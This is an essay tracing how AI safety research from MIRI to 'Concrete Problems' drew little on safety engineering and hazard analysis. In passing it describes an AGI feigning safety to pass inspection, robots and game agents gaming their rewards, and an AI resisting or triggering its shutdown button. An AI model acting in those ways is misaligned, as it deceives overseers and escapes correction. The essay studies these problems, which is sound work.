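In MIRI's *John Fox on AI safety*, Fox, who knew hazard analysis, gave a similar answer. He expected HAZOP, a procedure from chemical engineering, to be adequate for household robots and simple hospital robots, since these do only a few things. For medical superintelligence, or for an AGI used in many fields, he saw no convincing reason to believe that existing techniques could guarantee safety. He added that it was unclear what "safe" meant in computational terms. However, HAZOP does not guarantee the safety of chemical plants either.

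John Ridgway, a retired Englishman who had trained as a physicist and gone into software, was the guest closest to an ordinary safety engineer. In 28 years of work on road traffic systems, he had prepared a safety case for the computers that manage traffic on the M42 motorway. In MIRI's *John Ridgway on safety-critical systems* (2014), Muehlhauser asked whether his colleagues knew the philosophy of probability and the psychology of bias. Ridgway said that they did not, that he had found it very hard to interest them, and that nobody had mentioned either subject in their training.

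Ridgway thought this ignorance led to bad engineering. He had seen elaborate fault trees filled with probabilities that were only "expert" opinion. Engineers were treating their own lack of knowledge as if it were the random failure of a component. This is a serious criticism of standard practice, and MIRI's researchers, who had studied probability closely, were well placed to take it further. But Muehlhauser did not ask how Ridgway had built a safety case, what had gone into it, or whether it had uncovered anything. In fairness, he was following up several newsletter articles Ridgway had written about philosophy and psychology.

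Ridgway did volunteer a problem from practice. British law requires organisations to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", so they may leave a moderate risk in place if reducing it further would be disproportionately costly. Another principle is that a change to a system must not increase its total risk. The two principles are easy to follow together when one organisation owns all the risks. When there are several owners, each can meet its duty to reduce its own risk by shifting some of it to the others, and Ridgway doubted that anybody had worked out the ethics of this.

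MIRI also asked Roger Schell, a computer security engineer and retired Air Force colonel, whether research on a distant danger could be useful. Muehlhauser proposed a precedent, the confinement problem of stopping a program from leaking information that it is allowed to read. The computer scientist Butler Lampson had described it in 1973, long before anybody detected such an attack. In MIRI's *Roger Schell on long-term computer security research* (2014), Schell agreed and traced the work back further, to government reports of 1970 and 1972. But he did not expect to find many more examples, and said that even the few he knew of had not notably met the challenge when it arrived. The Multics operating system had anticipated cloud computing by decades, and Intel had built some of Multics's security features into its chips, but neither Intel nor the company behind Multics got much in return.

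MIRI later cited this interview as a source of further "success cases" of long-term research, a more optimistic description than Schell's own. Jonathan Millen, a security researcher with a doctorate in mathematics, had also been cautious, telling MIRI that long-term efforts to remove vulnerabilities are risky and that their results may be inadequate.

### The reference list of August 2014

In August 2014, MIRI published *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering*, a post that put much of this reading to use. It has 23 references. The same seven classes as before give this count:

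| Class | References | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The community's own work | 11 | Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the Klein and Schell interviews |
| Software verification and dependability | 6 | Spears, Menzies and Pecheur on verifying AI |
| Machine learning and AI | 3 | Russell and Norvig's textbook |
| Mathematics, logic and decision theory | 1 | Harper and Licata on type theory |
| Philosophy, ethics and futurism | 1 | John Storrs Hall |
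| System safety and accident research | 1 | Rushby on safety cases |
| Other | 0 | |

Verification accounts for about a quarter of the list, up from three of the 89 references in Yampolskiy and Fox's paper. The two interviews add more material on verification. They count as community work because Muehlhauser conducted them, but a reader who follows the link finds an outside expert, which is an improvement on the usual chain of forum posts.

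Rushby's paper, the only entry under system safety, fits the category loosely. It appeared at a conference on computer safety and discusses safety cases, but it focuses on the logic of the argument, and Rushby is best known for work on verification. MIRI cites it in half a sentence and may well have found it through Klein, who had recommended it six months earlier.

MIRI also cites Air Force research by Hinchman and colleagues (2012) on assuring the safety of autonomous flight software, quoting them to show that nobody can test such software fully. In the quoted passage, they say that for complex systems "safety is really risk hazard analysis", meaning that the system appears safe after a certain amount of testing, and they call for fundamental change. This is the post's only mention of hazard analysis. A reader who knew the term only from there would take it for a poor substitute for proof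 and would not learn that hazard analysis can be done before anything exists to test.

MIRI had come across a better source, Leveson (2012). When Muehlhauser asked Schell about promising research, two months before *Groundwork* appeared, he listed eight things that experts in software safety would recommend: formal verification, program synthesis (generating programs automatically from specifications), simplex architectures, verified software libraries, formal checks on requirements, a DARPA programme on high-assurance vehicles, "systems-based approaches like Leveson (2012)", and tools that make such methods easier to use. *Groundwork* covers the other seven but does not mention Leveson in its text or references.

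Muehlhauser was probably referring to *Engineering a Safer World*, the book that explains STPA. MIRI therefore knew of Leveson's work and knew that experts thought it important. It is unclear why the work was later left out. Muehlhauser is thanked for feedback in the post's acknowledgements, so someone else may have written the post and may not have known the book. Nothing suggests that anyone at MIRI read the book and rejected it.

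### Why MIRI chose mathematics

*Groundwork* divides research on AGI safety into two kinds. Verification-directed research develops tools for checking that a complex system matches its specification. Requirements-directed research is about working out what people should want from an AGI, and what sort of system could provide it. MIRI proposed to do this with toy models, small mathematical descriptions of an idealised machine. Researchers would specify a desirable property, try to build a model that has it, and study what goes wrong.

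One such property was stability in a machine that rewrites itself. Its designers might accept occasional mistakes in how it recognises objects, but they would want strong assurance about the part that approves changes to its own code. MIRI's models of such machines had run into logical paradoxes about systems that reason about themselves. Other properties concerned a machine that learns what its users want, or one that helps keep itself within limits and doesn't look for loopholes in them.

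MIRI chose mostly requirements-directed work. Leveson would have agreed that the problem often lies in the requirements, as it did with the Mars Polar Lander. But engineers already had procedures for finding missing requirements, such as the train-door analysis. MIRI's scheme omits these procedures from both its ways of checking a specification and its ways of arriving at one.

MIRI gave two main reasons for its choice. It expected theory to help it understand the whole problem better, and therefore make better decisions about what to study next. It also observed that the relevant mathematics was "much less crowded" than verification. There was not yet a field where a newcomer could find open problems, journals, supervisors or colleagues. The choice was sensible for a small institute, because verification already had people like Klein and a few more would have made little difference. But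 the same reasoning would have favoured hazard analysis of advanced AI, which nobody was doing either.

The more fundamental argument was that an AGI could go wrong in ways that ordinary software does not. To be useful, it must model the world, including its programmers. If passing a safety inspection would help it pursue its goals, it might choose whatever behaviour makes it look safe to the inspectors. MIRI called this deception, but warned against imagining a human liar. The machine would simply have found, through planning, that someone's mistaken belief was useful. Researchers who used only the categories of conventional software might never think of this kind of failure.

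This difference is real, because an ordinary machine has nothing to gain from passing its inspection. An analyst using STPA would at least consider the problem, since the method requires asking how a controller, here the human overseers, could come to hold wrong information about the thing it controls. But a safety engineer who distrusts a sensor will often add a second one, and this helps much less if the machine can choose what both of them report. The standard methods would have needed changes, and researchers did not begin to test how large those changes must be until 2023. MIRI concluded that AGI was "a fundamentally new kind of safety challenge" and needed basic theory first. It did not try a hazard analysis to see where it would fail.

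Its audience may also have mattered. In January 2014, Muehlhauser discussed strategy with Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science at Stanford. According to MIRI's summary (2014), Steinhardt thought the institute was culturally too distant from other researchers. He would have argued for AI safety by pointing to bad outcomes from poorly engineered systems and the growing reliance on autonomous ones. Muehlhauser replied that he had once drafted something like this, titled "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but that some people weren't excited by the framing.

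### Soares's three kinds of safety work

In December 2015, Nate Soares of MIRI turned the choice into a general scheme in *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*. He asks readers to imagine people who invented aircraft before calculus and now want to land on the Moon.

Safety engineering keeps a rocket from exploding and protects its crew. In AI, it would include making software easier to inspect, making it fail gracefully when somebody tries to trick it, and giving operators early warning of problems. Target selection means deciding where the rocket should land or, in AI, what people should use a powerful system for. Alignment theory is about how to reach that target. People without calculus could build a rocket by trial and error, but they wouldn't know where to point it, because the Moon moves and the rocket's path curves.

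MIRI's work on alignment theory looked abstract, and the analogy was partly a defence of this. Soares compared the work to asking how fast one would have to fire a cannonball to put it into orbit around a perfectly round Earth with no air. Somebody who can't answer that question is not ready to plan a real rocket launch, even though nobody intends to fire rockets out of cannons. For AI, Soares asked whether researchers with an enormously powerful computer, an automated factory and plenty of money could program the computer to make as much diamond as possible. If they could do this reliably, Soares thought, they would have solved a large part of the alignment problem.

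Soares's practical reason for this order of work was that very capable AI might be decades away and might look nothing like existing software, so it was hard to tell which engineering approaches would be useful. Theory, he argued, could be abstract enough to apply to many possible designs. Like the lack of a design, this argument was a better reason to put off an FMEA than to put off STPA.

The scheme left safety engineering to the people who build AI. Soares described it as a normal part of designing any machine whose failure could kill people, "rather than a separate discipline", and wrote that day-to-day safety work in aerospace doesn't depend on committees of ethicists supervising the engineers.

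Some of the evidence supports Soares. Leveson reports that universities usually teach safety within another engineering subject, and both Leveson and Ridgway came to it from other fields. Safety engineers also agree that designers should consider safety from the start rather than rely on inspection to add it at the end.

But the statement is wrong as a description of the profession. The American military had required system safety programmes for almost fifty years and had a separate standard for them. Ridgway told MIRI that in Britain an independent safety assessor would normally be a chartered engineer and a recognised expert, and that the job makes sense only if the assessor is independent of the design team. SCSC (2022), a newsletter to which Ridgway contributed, covers thirty years of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, so practitioners had had their own association for more than two decades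 when Soares wrote.

People could also train for the work. In a University of York profile, Simon Burton traces an interest in systems safety engineering to a doctorate begun in 1997. Philippa Ryan took a doctorate in avionics software safety at York and later joined the safety-critical systems industry, according to another of the university's profiles. The university now has a chair in the subject, and its holder also directs a centre for doctoral training, according to the university's *Professor Ibrahim Habli*.

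A more direct reason for doubt is that the Air Force created system safety as a separate activity partly because the arrangement Soares described had failed on the Atlas missiles. If safety engineers know things that other engineers don't, people won't learn those things just by building AI.

### What recruits had to study

MIRI's study lists show what it expected a newcomer to know. The first was by Louie Helm, and MIRI called it "Recommended Courses for MIRI Math Researchers" when announcing its replacement. Helm recommended 22 subjects, from cognitive science and linear algebra to model theory and quantum computing. They did not include safety engineering, but they did include automated program verification, which Helm justified on the grounds that large unverified programs are reliably full of errors. Working through this list had been Soares's first step towards a job at MIRI.

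Soares provided the replacement in *A Guide to MIRI's Research*. It is narrower, starting with set theory, logic and probability, followed by MIRI's own research topics. Program verification appears near the end, under "Other Tools", among subjects that are useful but not necessary. Soares notes that MIRI was not then concerned with verifying real programs, and that it remains difficult to tell whether a specification describes what people want. It too omits safety engineering, though this is perhaps less surprising in a list of prerequisites for mathematical papers than in a general introduction to AI safety.

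One of MIRI's research topics was how to build a corrigible AI, meaning one that cooperates when its makers try to correct it. MIRI was studying how to make such an AI shut down when somebody presses a button. Engineers have fitted machines with emergency stops for generations, but Soares calls the field "basically brand-new" and tells recruits that they can catch up by reading a paper or two. The mathematical problem was new. An AI choosing actions to achieve a goal may have a reason to stop anyone from pressing the button, or to press it itself, and the papers looked for preferences that would give it neither reason. But whether a shutdown works also depends on who is watching, what they can see, and whether they dare to stop an expensive machine on a suspicion, and the reading list for recruits included nothing about these questions.

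By 2015, MIRI had taken from safety-critical engineering the ideal of a system that people understand well enough to prove things about. It had cited the verification literature and talked to several of the field's leading figures, but had not verified any real software. It had borrowed much less from hazard analysis, mainly the words "hazard" and "failure mode".

MIRI's interviewees also said a lot about how organisations fail to use existing safety techniques. In the early 1990s, Fox had led a project on methods for building trustworthy medical AI. He told MIRI that commercial suppliers had shown little interest because they were concentrating on getting and keeping customers, and that AI would probably need regulation like that of the drug industry. Schell told MIRI of reports that aerospace companies had discouraged reusable security software because they earned money by solving the same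 problem again for each customer. Schell had a commercial interest in the subject, having co-founded a company that sold high-assurance systems, but Fox's experience in medicine was similar. MIRI did not make this a research topic. Soares added strategy as a fourth kind of safety work, but his examples were arms races and treaties between countries, not decisions inside the companies that would build the machines.

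## Machine learning researchers define accidents in their own terms, 2016–2018

When Jacob Steinhardt discussed strategy with MIRI in January 2014, he wanted to argue for AI safety by pointing to the bad results of poorly engineered systems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which he wrote with five others, helped to bring that argument to machine learning researchers. It described five ways in which a learning system can do harm by accident and suggested experiments on each. The paper came out in June 2016, six months after Soares's rocket analogy, and moved the discussion from idealised machines to programs that people could run.

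### Where the authors looked

Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Steinhardt was at Stanford, Paul Christiano was at Berkeley, and John Schulman was at OpenAI, then a few months old. Amodei had built speech recognisers. Olah worked on showing what neural networks have learned. Schulman worked on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Christiano had close ties to the older safety community and had co-written a 2014 paper on Löb's theorem with Yudkowsky and others. Steinhardt had come closest to safety-critical engineering, with a 2012 paper on verifying that an unpredictable physical system stays within a given region for a given time. None of their own earlier works that the six cite is about hazard analysis.

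Conn's *Transcript* (2016) records an August 2016 podcast for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology, in which Amodei explained how the paper came about. He had noticed that a speech recogniser could do almost as well as a person on clean recordings of American speakers but did terribly on accented or noisy ones. Google's photo software had labelled people of colour as gorillas. With failures like these in mind, Amodei "did what any researcher does" and searched the machine learning literature. He found relevant work, but it was scattered among specialists who had little to do with one another, and much of it predated the recent advances in neural networks.

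He also knew the work of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, whom he described as coming from outside machine learning. He found their work thought-provoking but preferred to study systems that people had built or soon would, because researchers could use these to test and correct their ideas. Olah (2016) gave a similar reason in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the paper, calling most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative".

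Amodei thus placed the paper between two bodies of writing and did not mention a third, written by people who prevent accidents in aircraft and chemical plants. One conversation is weak evidence of what someone has read, but the paper's reference list is consistent with it. The search made sense for someone who wanted to know how speech recognisers fail, but it could only find what machine learning researchers had published.

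While interviewing Amodei on the podcast, Seth Baum recalled a remark by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that civil engineers don't talk about building bridges that don't fall down, because they just call it building bridges. Soares had said something similar about aerospace. Baum also recalled that when he talked to his fellow engineers about the social effects of their research, they would hear him out and more or less tell him to get back to work.

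### A cleaning robot and five problems

A machine learning system usually has an objective function, a formula that scores how well it is doing. For a speech recogniser this might be the share of words it gets right. Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where in the design process something went wrong. The designers may have chosen the wrong objective. They may have a good objective but be unable to afford to evaluate it often. Or the system may do harm because it is still learning, or has learned from unsuitable data. An imaginary robot that cleans offices illustrates the five problems:

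- Negative side effects (wrong objective): the robot knocks over a vase because its objective covers only the cleaning.
- Reward hacking (wrong objective): the robot earns its reward for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight (expensive objective): the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can't ask somebody about every object.
- Safe exploration (learning): while trying out ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop into an electrical socket.
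- Distributional shift (learning): the robot learned its job in a factory and uses factory chemicals in the office.

The designers could add a penalty for breaking vases, but an office contains too many breakable things to list. Amodei and colleagues therefore look for general remedies, such as penalising the robot for any change to its surroundings, measured as the distance d(s_i, s_0) between the present state s_i and the starting state s_0. A robot with this penalty would also try to stop everyone else from changing anything. A better version compares the present state with the one that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing. This version needs a definition of "nothing", since a robot that suddenly stops acting while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

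Reward hacking is equally hard to rule out case by case. A designer might notice that a robot uses bleach roughly in proportion to the cleaning it does, and reward it for using bleach. The robot could then earn the reward by pouring bleach down the drain.

Some of the proposed remedies resemble ones that engineers already used. The paper suggests combining several reward functions, because a system will find it harder to cheat them all, but warns that some bad behaviour might defeat all of them together. Engineers knew this problem from redundant parts with a shared weakness, such as Challenger's two O-rings. The paper also suggests a small, highly reliable "core" that ensures reasonable behaviour from the rest of the system, which is close to the simplex architecture that Gerwin Klein had described to MIRI. It cites no safety engineering for either idea. It adds that remedies for side effects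 would not replace extensive testing, or careful thought by designers about the "individual failure modes" of each system. An FMEA is a procedure for that kind of thought, but the paper doesn't mention it and uses the term "failure modes" without a citation, which is the lightest level of borrowing.

### A live missile and two definitions

In their abstract, Amodei and colleagues define accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". Their introduction lists the kinds of poor design: a wrong objective function, carelessness about the learning process, or some other mistake in implementing machine learning. In system safety, a loss can have any cause, so Rising and Leveson (2018) describe safety as "freedom from undesired and unplanned loss events".

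Leveson and Thomas recount an incident that shows the difference. US Navy aircraft were ferrying missiles. As part of a planned test, one pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile from a better position.

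The software did what its designers had intended, and the substitution might be useful in combat, but it conflicted with the test plan. Amodei and colleagues' definition covers the incident only if "design" includes the test plan and the pilot's briefing. An analyst who starts with the loss, such as the death of the crew in front, has to consider the briefing as well as the code.

But knowing the loss does not explain why the software fired. Suppose engineers had trained it with a reward for hitting whatever the pilot aimed at. Firing the live missile would then be a negative side effect, because the reward depends only on hitting the target, whether or not the pilot is in an exercise. A machine learning researcher could start work from that diagnosis, but not from a list of losses until somebody had done the rest of the hazard analysis.

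Reward hacking also adds a cause of accidents that a conventional analysis could easily miss. Most analysts studying the train doors would consider a failed or missing sensor, but not a controller that had covered its own sensor. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess has a reason to block its own view in the same way. The machine learning researchers had therefore found something useful to safety engineers, whose methods could also have helped the researchers.

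### The 170 references

The reference list of *Concrete Problems* has 170 entries, one of them a second version of the same paper. With statistics, econometrics and operations research counted as mathematics, they fall into the seven classes like this:

| Class | References | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning and AI | 108 | Neural networks, reinforcement learning, fairness |
| The community's own work | 24 | Bostrom, MIRI, Christiano's and Steinhardt's blogs |
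| Mathematics, logic and decision theory | 22 | Statistics and econometrics (15) |
| Software verification and dependability | 6 | Aircraft collision avoidance |
| Philosophy, ethics and futurism | 2 | Responses to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* |
| System safety and accident research | 0 | |
| Other | 8 | Automation and jobs, robot law |

The division between the first two rows is not clear-cut. Theoretical papers on how an advanced AI might tamper with its reward count here as community work, while two Berkeley papers on learning what people want and on off-switches count as machine learning. Moving these papers between the two rows would not affect the empty row.

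"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" notes that systems with harmful and unexpected results occur in almost any engineering discipline. The only work it cites there is a blog post on the safety of AI by Steinhardt, who is also a machine learning researcher. The citation stays within the field, much as LessWrong posts cited other LessWrong posts.

Work on verification makes up under 4% of the reference list in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", down from about a quarter of MIRI's 2014 list. Amodei and colleagues give a few sentences to researchers who study cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical machinery. They praise an "impressive and successful effort" to verify the American aircraft collision avoidance system and mention similar work on road traffic. André Platzer, one of MIRI's interviewees, co-wrote two of the papers they cite there. They add that this community had not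 paid much attention to modern machine learning, for which formal verification is often not feasible.

They were right that proof was difficult. Two years later, in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) described a method as a breakthrough because it had verified eight-layer networks with 300 nodes of a common type, which were tiny by the standards of the time. But hazard analysis is still possible when proof is difficult. Most of Thomas's table for the train doors would be the same if a neural network interpreted camera images of the doorway. Finding out why the network was wrong would be harder, but the analyst could still require the doors to stay open whenever a second sensor detected a person.

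The authors were quite willing to read outside their field when they needed a tool. For distributional shift they went to statisticians. Suppose that a system learns from inputs x with the distribution p₀ and then has to work with the distribution p*. If the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same, researchers can estimate how well it will do by giving each training example the weight

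p*(x) / p₀(x)

Suppose 10% of the robot's training images come from offices and 90% from factories, but it will spend 90% of its time in offices. Each office image then gets a weight of 9 and each factory image a weight of 1/9. If only one training image in a thousand came from an office, each office image would have a weight of 900, and the estimate would depend almost entirely on a few images.

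The assumption that the relation stays the same also cannot be tested without correct answers from the new setting, so the system might fail without anyone noticing. Amodei and colleagues therefore turned to econometrics, the statistics of economic data, whose practitioners had long worked with models they knew to be incomplete. In the simplest example, an outcome is y = w·x + v, where v is noise that averages zero for every x. An analyst can recover w without knowing anything else about the noise, and the answer remains correct if the mix of inputs changes. The econometric sources they cite go back to 1949.

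One of the three works they cite for a related technique, the generalised method of moments, is a chapter on economic sociology called "Networks and economic life", presumably by mistake. The rest of the econometrics is relevant, and they could turn it into algorithms to run on data. Hazard analysis is less convenient because it produces requirements that somebody then has to meet.

### Harm, risk and uncertainty

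In October 2016, Varshney and Alemzadeh began with the engineering literature in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, seeking a definition of safety that would apply to any use of machine learning. Kush Varshney worked on data science and algorithms at IBM. Homa Alemzadeh, an electrical and computer engineer at the University of Virginia, had just completed a doctorate on the resilience of computer-controlled medical devices. She had also published two papers on surgical robots with Leveson. One examined 14 years of reports of problems in robotic surgery, and the other was a "systems-theoretic safety assessment".

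At least five of the paper's 54 references concern engineering safety or accidents, including both papers with Leveson. A few more deal with dependable computing and the testing of self-driving cars. The paper's definition of safety comes from Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson's "Principles of engineering safety", a 2008 article in a journal on reliability and system safety. It defines safety as reducing both risk and epistemic uncertainty about outcomes bad enough to count as harm. Risk is the expected cost when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge and includes cases where the probabilities are unknown.

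Ordinary machine learning addresses only the first of these. Given m examples, training looks for the rule h with the smallest average loss,

(1/m) × Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where L measures how far the prediction h(xᵢ) is from the correct answer yᵢ. (This "loss" is a measure of error and has nothing to do with a loss in system safety.) A low average is what an advertiser wants, because the advertiser makes millions of predictions and no single one matters much. It means less to a patient having one operation. The patient may be unlike anybody in the training data, in which case the prediction rests on assumptions built into the model, and L may treat a fatal mistake like any other.

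Varshney and Alemzadeh take four strategies from Möller and Hansson and look for a machine learning version of each:

| Strategy | Engineering example | Machine learning version |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Keep hydrogen out of an airship | Use models people can read, and only inputs that cause the outcome |
| Safety reserves | Build for more than the expected load | Limit how bad the model can be under the worst plausible conditions |
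| Safe fail | An electrical fuse | Let the model decline to answer and pass the case to a person |
| Procedural safeguards | Audits, training, warning signs | Publish the data, and design software that warns inexperienced users |

The second row shows that an engineering idea may need adapting before it fits machine learning. Engineers express reserves as a ratio (a safety factor) or a difference (a safety margin), and the two can favour different models. Suppose the best possible models have error rates of 1% in one condition and 10% in another. Model A has error rates of 2% and 12%, and model B has 1.4% and 14%. A's worst ratio to the best possible model is 2 and B's is 1.4, so a safety factor favours B. A's worst difference is two percentage points and B's is four, so a safety margin favours A.

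The third strategy can fail on cases unlike the training data. Classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories) usually report low confidence when a case lies close to the boundary between two categories. In a region with no training data, however, the position of the boundary is little more than a guess, so the answer can be unreliable even for a case far from it. Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend that a person always examine unusual cases.

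They had tried some of this at IBM, on a model to predict which employees would resign. The model consisted of readable rules, so the team could see that it was relying on the contracts of people from a company IBM had acquired. Those employees had agreed to stay for a fixed time, so the pattern was real but temporary. The data might also contain unusual cases, such as an employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion, and a person had to review these individually.

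Varshney and Alemzadeh's paper adapts safety engineering concepts, with proper citations, but does not carry out a safety engineering procedure. It contains no worksheet or list of losses for a particular system. Alemzadeh's earlier studies of surgical robots, which the paper cites, came much closer to applying a safety engineering method. The paper also defines safety more narrowly than Leveson does. Varshney and Alemzadeh do not count biased job advertisements as a safety issue, because any harm is delayed and hypothetical. An analyst using STPA would let stakeholders decide whether worse job prospects count as a loss.

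The two groups seem to have worked separately. Varshney presented a workshop paper called "Engineering safety in machine learning" in February 2016, four months before *Concrete Problems*, which does not cite it. Varshney and Alemzadeh do not cite *Concrete Problems* either, even in a revised version that refers to work from 2017. Machine learning researchers could therefore approach the subject through engineering in 2016, using their own vocabulary.

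### What counted as the literature in 2018

In May 2018, Everitt and two colleagues at the Australian National University published a review to guide newcomers to AGI safety. It shows which of these approaches the field adopted. The review treats *Concrete Problems* as one of the main research agendas, alongside those of MIRI, DeepMind, Berkeley and the Future of Life Institute, and includes a diagram of how the agendas overlap. It does not mention Varshney and Alemzadeh, and none of its roughly 210 references is by Leveson or about accident investigation.

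The review covers future machines with human-level ability or above, so conventional fields such as railway safety are outside its scope. Its reference list is still wide-ranging and includes David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature*, newspaper articles on the AI race, and a computer game about making paperclips. The section on public policy mentions two international standards bodies, but the review does not discuss engineering standards as a source of technical methods.

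Machine learning researchers use some engineering words in a different sense. To an engineer, "reliability" means meeting a specification. In their review, Everitt and colleagues use it for the problem of making an agent keep the goals its designers gave it, and they discuss self-modification and decision theory under that heading. A reliability engineer and someone who knew the word only from this review would misunderstand each other.

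They warn that the biggest safety problem may be one nobody has thought of, because people take no precautions against it. They draw this lesson from Yudkowsky's essay on the "security mindset", the habit of distrusting anything that is not guaranteed to go right. In hazard analysis, engineers try to make this distrust routine, so that an analyst doesn't have to rely on having the right frame of mind.

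The review also shows how productive the machine learning approach had been. Amodei had promised experiments in the podcast, and within two years there were several. In 2016, Amodei and Jack Clark reported that a program they had trained to race boats in a video game went in circles and crashed into things, because this earned more reward than winning. In 2017, Christiano, Amodei and others taught programs new behaviour by having people compare pairs of short video clips, so that nobody had to write the reward function by hand. Another group trained a "catastrophe detector" on human judgements to block dangerous actions during learning. It prevented every catastrophe in simple settings and many in more complicated ones.

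### The same problems on real roads

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, asked whether the original paper's categories explain what goes wrong when people use AI systems outside the laboratory. Their short workshop paper covers three of the five problems and compares each with one or two real cases. Although dated 2024, it cites nothing published after 2020. Roel Dobbe later criticised AI safety for neglecting system safety.

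Raji and Dobbe chose two fatal car crashes as their examples for safe exploration. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Arizona killed a woman who was crossing the road away from a crosswalk. The software had not identified her as a pedestrian, and the human operator who was in the car to prevent such a crash had been looking at a phone throughout the trip. Managers could review recordings of operators but rarely did. According to Raji and Dobbe, American accident investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In the other crash, in Florida in 2016, a Tesla on autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have taken over but relied too much on the system, which did not check drivers' attention well.

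Leveson sorts the causes of accidents into three levels that fit the Uber case. The lowest is the event itself, here the collision. The middle level contains the conditions that led directly to the event, such as a software flaw or an operator who missed something. The highest contains the reasons for those conditions, such as complacency, pressure to produce, or poor management oversight. The five problems belong almost entirely to the middle level and concern the software rather than the operator. Amodei and colleagues did consider human supervision of a learning system, but they worried that a person would be too slow or that the system would ask too often. At Uber, supervision failed even though the operator was present and paid to watch.

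The other cases are less convincing. As an example of side effects, Raji and Dobbe discuss a lawsuit against Netflix, which had exposed customers' viewing records in a competition to improve its recommendations. That was a company's decision, not the action of an algorithm pursuing its objective. Raji and Dobbe acknowledge this, since they want the category to include harm from building AI as well as from running it. For scalable oversight, they describe a cancer hospital in Houston that spent $62 million on IBM's Watson. The system learned from guidelines and journal articles because privacy law barred it from using patient records, and it could not adapt when four lung cancer patients responded to a new drug. But they date the drug to 2018 and cite a 2017 article for the end of the project, so although the drug may illustrate Watson's weakness, it can't have ended the project.

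There is a good case for the original framing. Amodei and colleagues never claimed that their five problems covered everything that can go wrong, and they listed fairness, privacy, misuse and policy as related subjects for others to pursue. Better perception might have saved both people on the road even with a distracted driver. The crashes are also a loose match for safe exploration. In the original paper, the danger comes from a program that tries out actions to see what happens, whereas the cars were collecting data while driving as well as they could. Distributional shift would have better described the problem of a car that had learned too little about white trucks against a bright sky, but Raji and Dobbe leave that category out.

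They also leave out reward hacking, the problem for which safety engineers had the fewest ready answers. They do establish, at least for the two crashes, that companies had human safeguards and that these did not work. Engineers had been investigating failures of that kind for decades, but a researcher who learned about accidents from *Concrete Problems* would not have known where to find their work.

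## How the field recruited, and why few safety engineers joined, 2017–2024

In 2017, a few dozen people worked full time on reducing the risks from advanced AI. By 2025 there were more than a thousand, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. 80,000 Hours is a career-advice non-profit that grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Even if everyone from 2017 had stayed, they would have been only about one in thirty of the people in the field in 2025, so what the field knew depended largely on who joined later. Much of the growth came from deliberate recruiting and training, and the recruiters wrote down what they were looking for.

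Nobody seems to have counted the safety engineers among the newcomers. The evidence that there were few is indirect and comes mostly from career guides, course lists and surveys. These show what kind of people the field wanted and what it gave them to read, but a safety engineer could have joined without using any of them.

### What the guides asked for

Two months after *Concrete Problems* appeared, Jan Leike, who later led alignment research at OpenAI, published *AI safety syllabus* (Leike, 2016), a guide for students preparing for technical work in the field. He put seven subjects first: machine learning, statistics, reinforcement learning, deep learning, artificial intelligence, game theory and philosophy. He listed three more as "more remotely related", including formal methods, the mathematical techniques behind verification. Like MIRI's study lists, the syllabus omits safety engineering.

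Leike told undergraduates to favour theoretical computer science courses over applied ones and to go on to a PhD in machine learning, statistics or a field close to AI. The syllabus lists 19 research groups that students might approach. It includes MIT because of Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist, although Leveson also worked there. The syllabus also lists 18 conferences, all on AI or fields that use it, such as computer vision and robotics.

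Later guides put more weight on practical skill with neural networks. The 80,000 Hours *AI safety researcher career review* described a PhD in machine learning as the usual first step, but said that neuroscientists might be able to enter without further study and that opportunities had recently opened up for social scientists. It did not mention people who had worked on the safety of aircraft or chemical plants.

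Its successor, 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, asks for a quantitative background and describes rough tests that some employers used to judge candidates. DeepMind's safety team wanted research engineers who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic would immediately interview anyone who could, in a few weeks, add a complex feature to a major machine learning library or fix a very serious bug in one. The Alignment Research Center, which hired theorists, would consider people with no research background if they were good at skills like designing algorithms and proving theorems. A safety engineer with ten years' experience writing safety cases for railway signals might have failed all three tests.

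The word "engineer" could also mislead safety engineers. 80,000 Hours' *Topic archive* lists a 2018 article, "ML engineering for AI safety & robustness", a guide to entering the field from an engineer at Google Brain. In these guides, as is usual in software companies, an engineer is a programmer who builds and trains models so that researchers can run experiments on them. An AI safety team that advertised for an engineer was therefore not looking for a safety engineer.

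The later 80,000 Hours guide suggests six starting points for learning about AI safety. One of them, the Center for AI Safety's course *Intro to ML Safety*, uses vocabulary closer to that of engineering. It divides research into withstanding hazards, identifying them and reducing hazards in the wider system, with alignment as a further topic.

Most of the guides sent newcomers to AI Safety Fundamentals, a programme originally called AGI Safety Fundamentals. An April 2024 update to Leike's syllabus recommends its courses, as do 80,000 Hours' later guide and Gabe M's *ML Safety Research Advice* (2024). The organisation Nonlinear had compiled a spreadsheet of courses, and in *If you want to learn technical AI safety* it singled out the programme's curriculum, by Richard Ngo.

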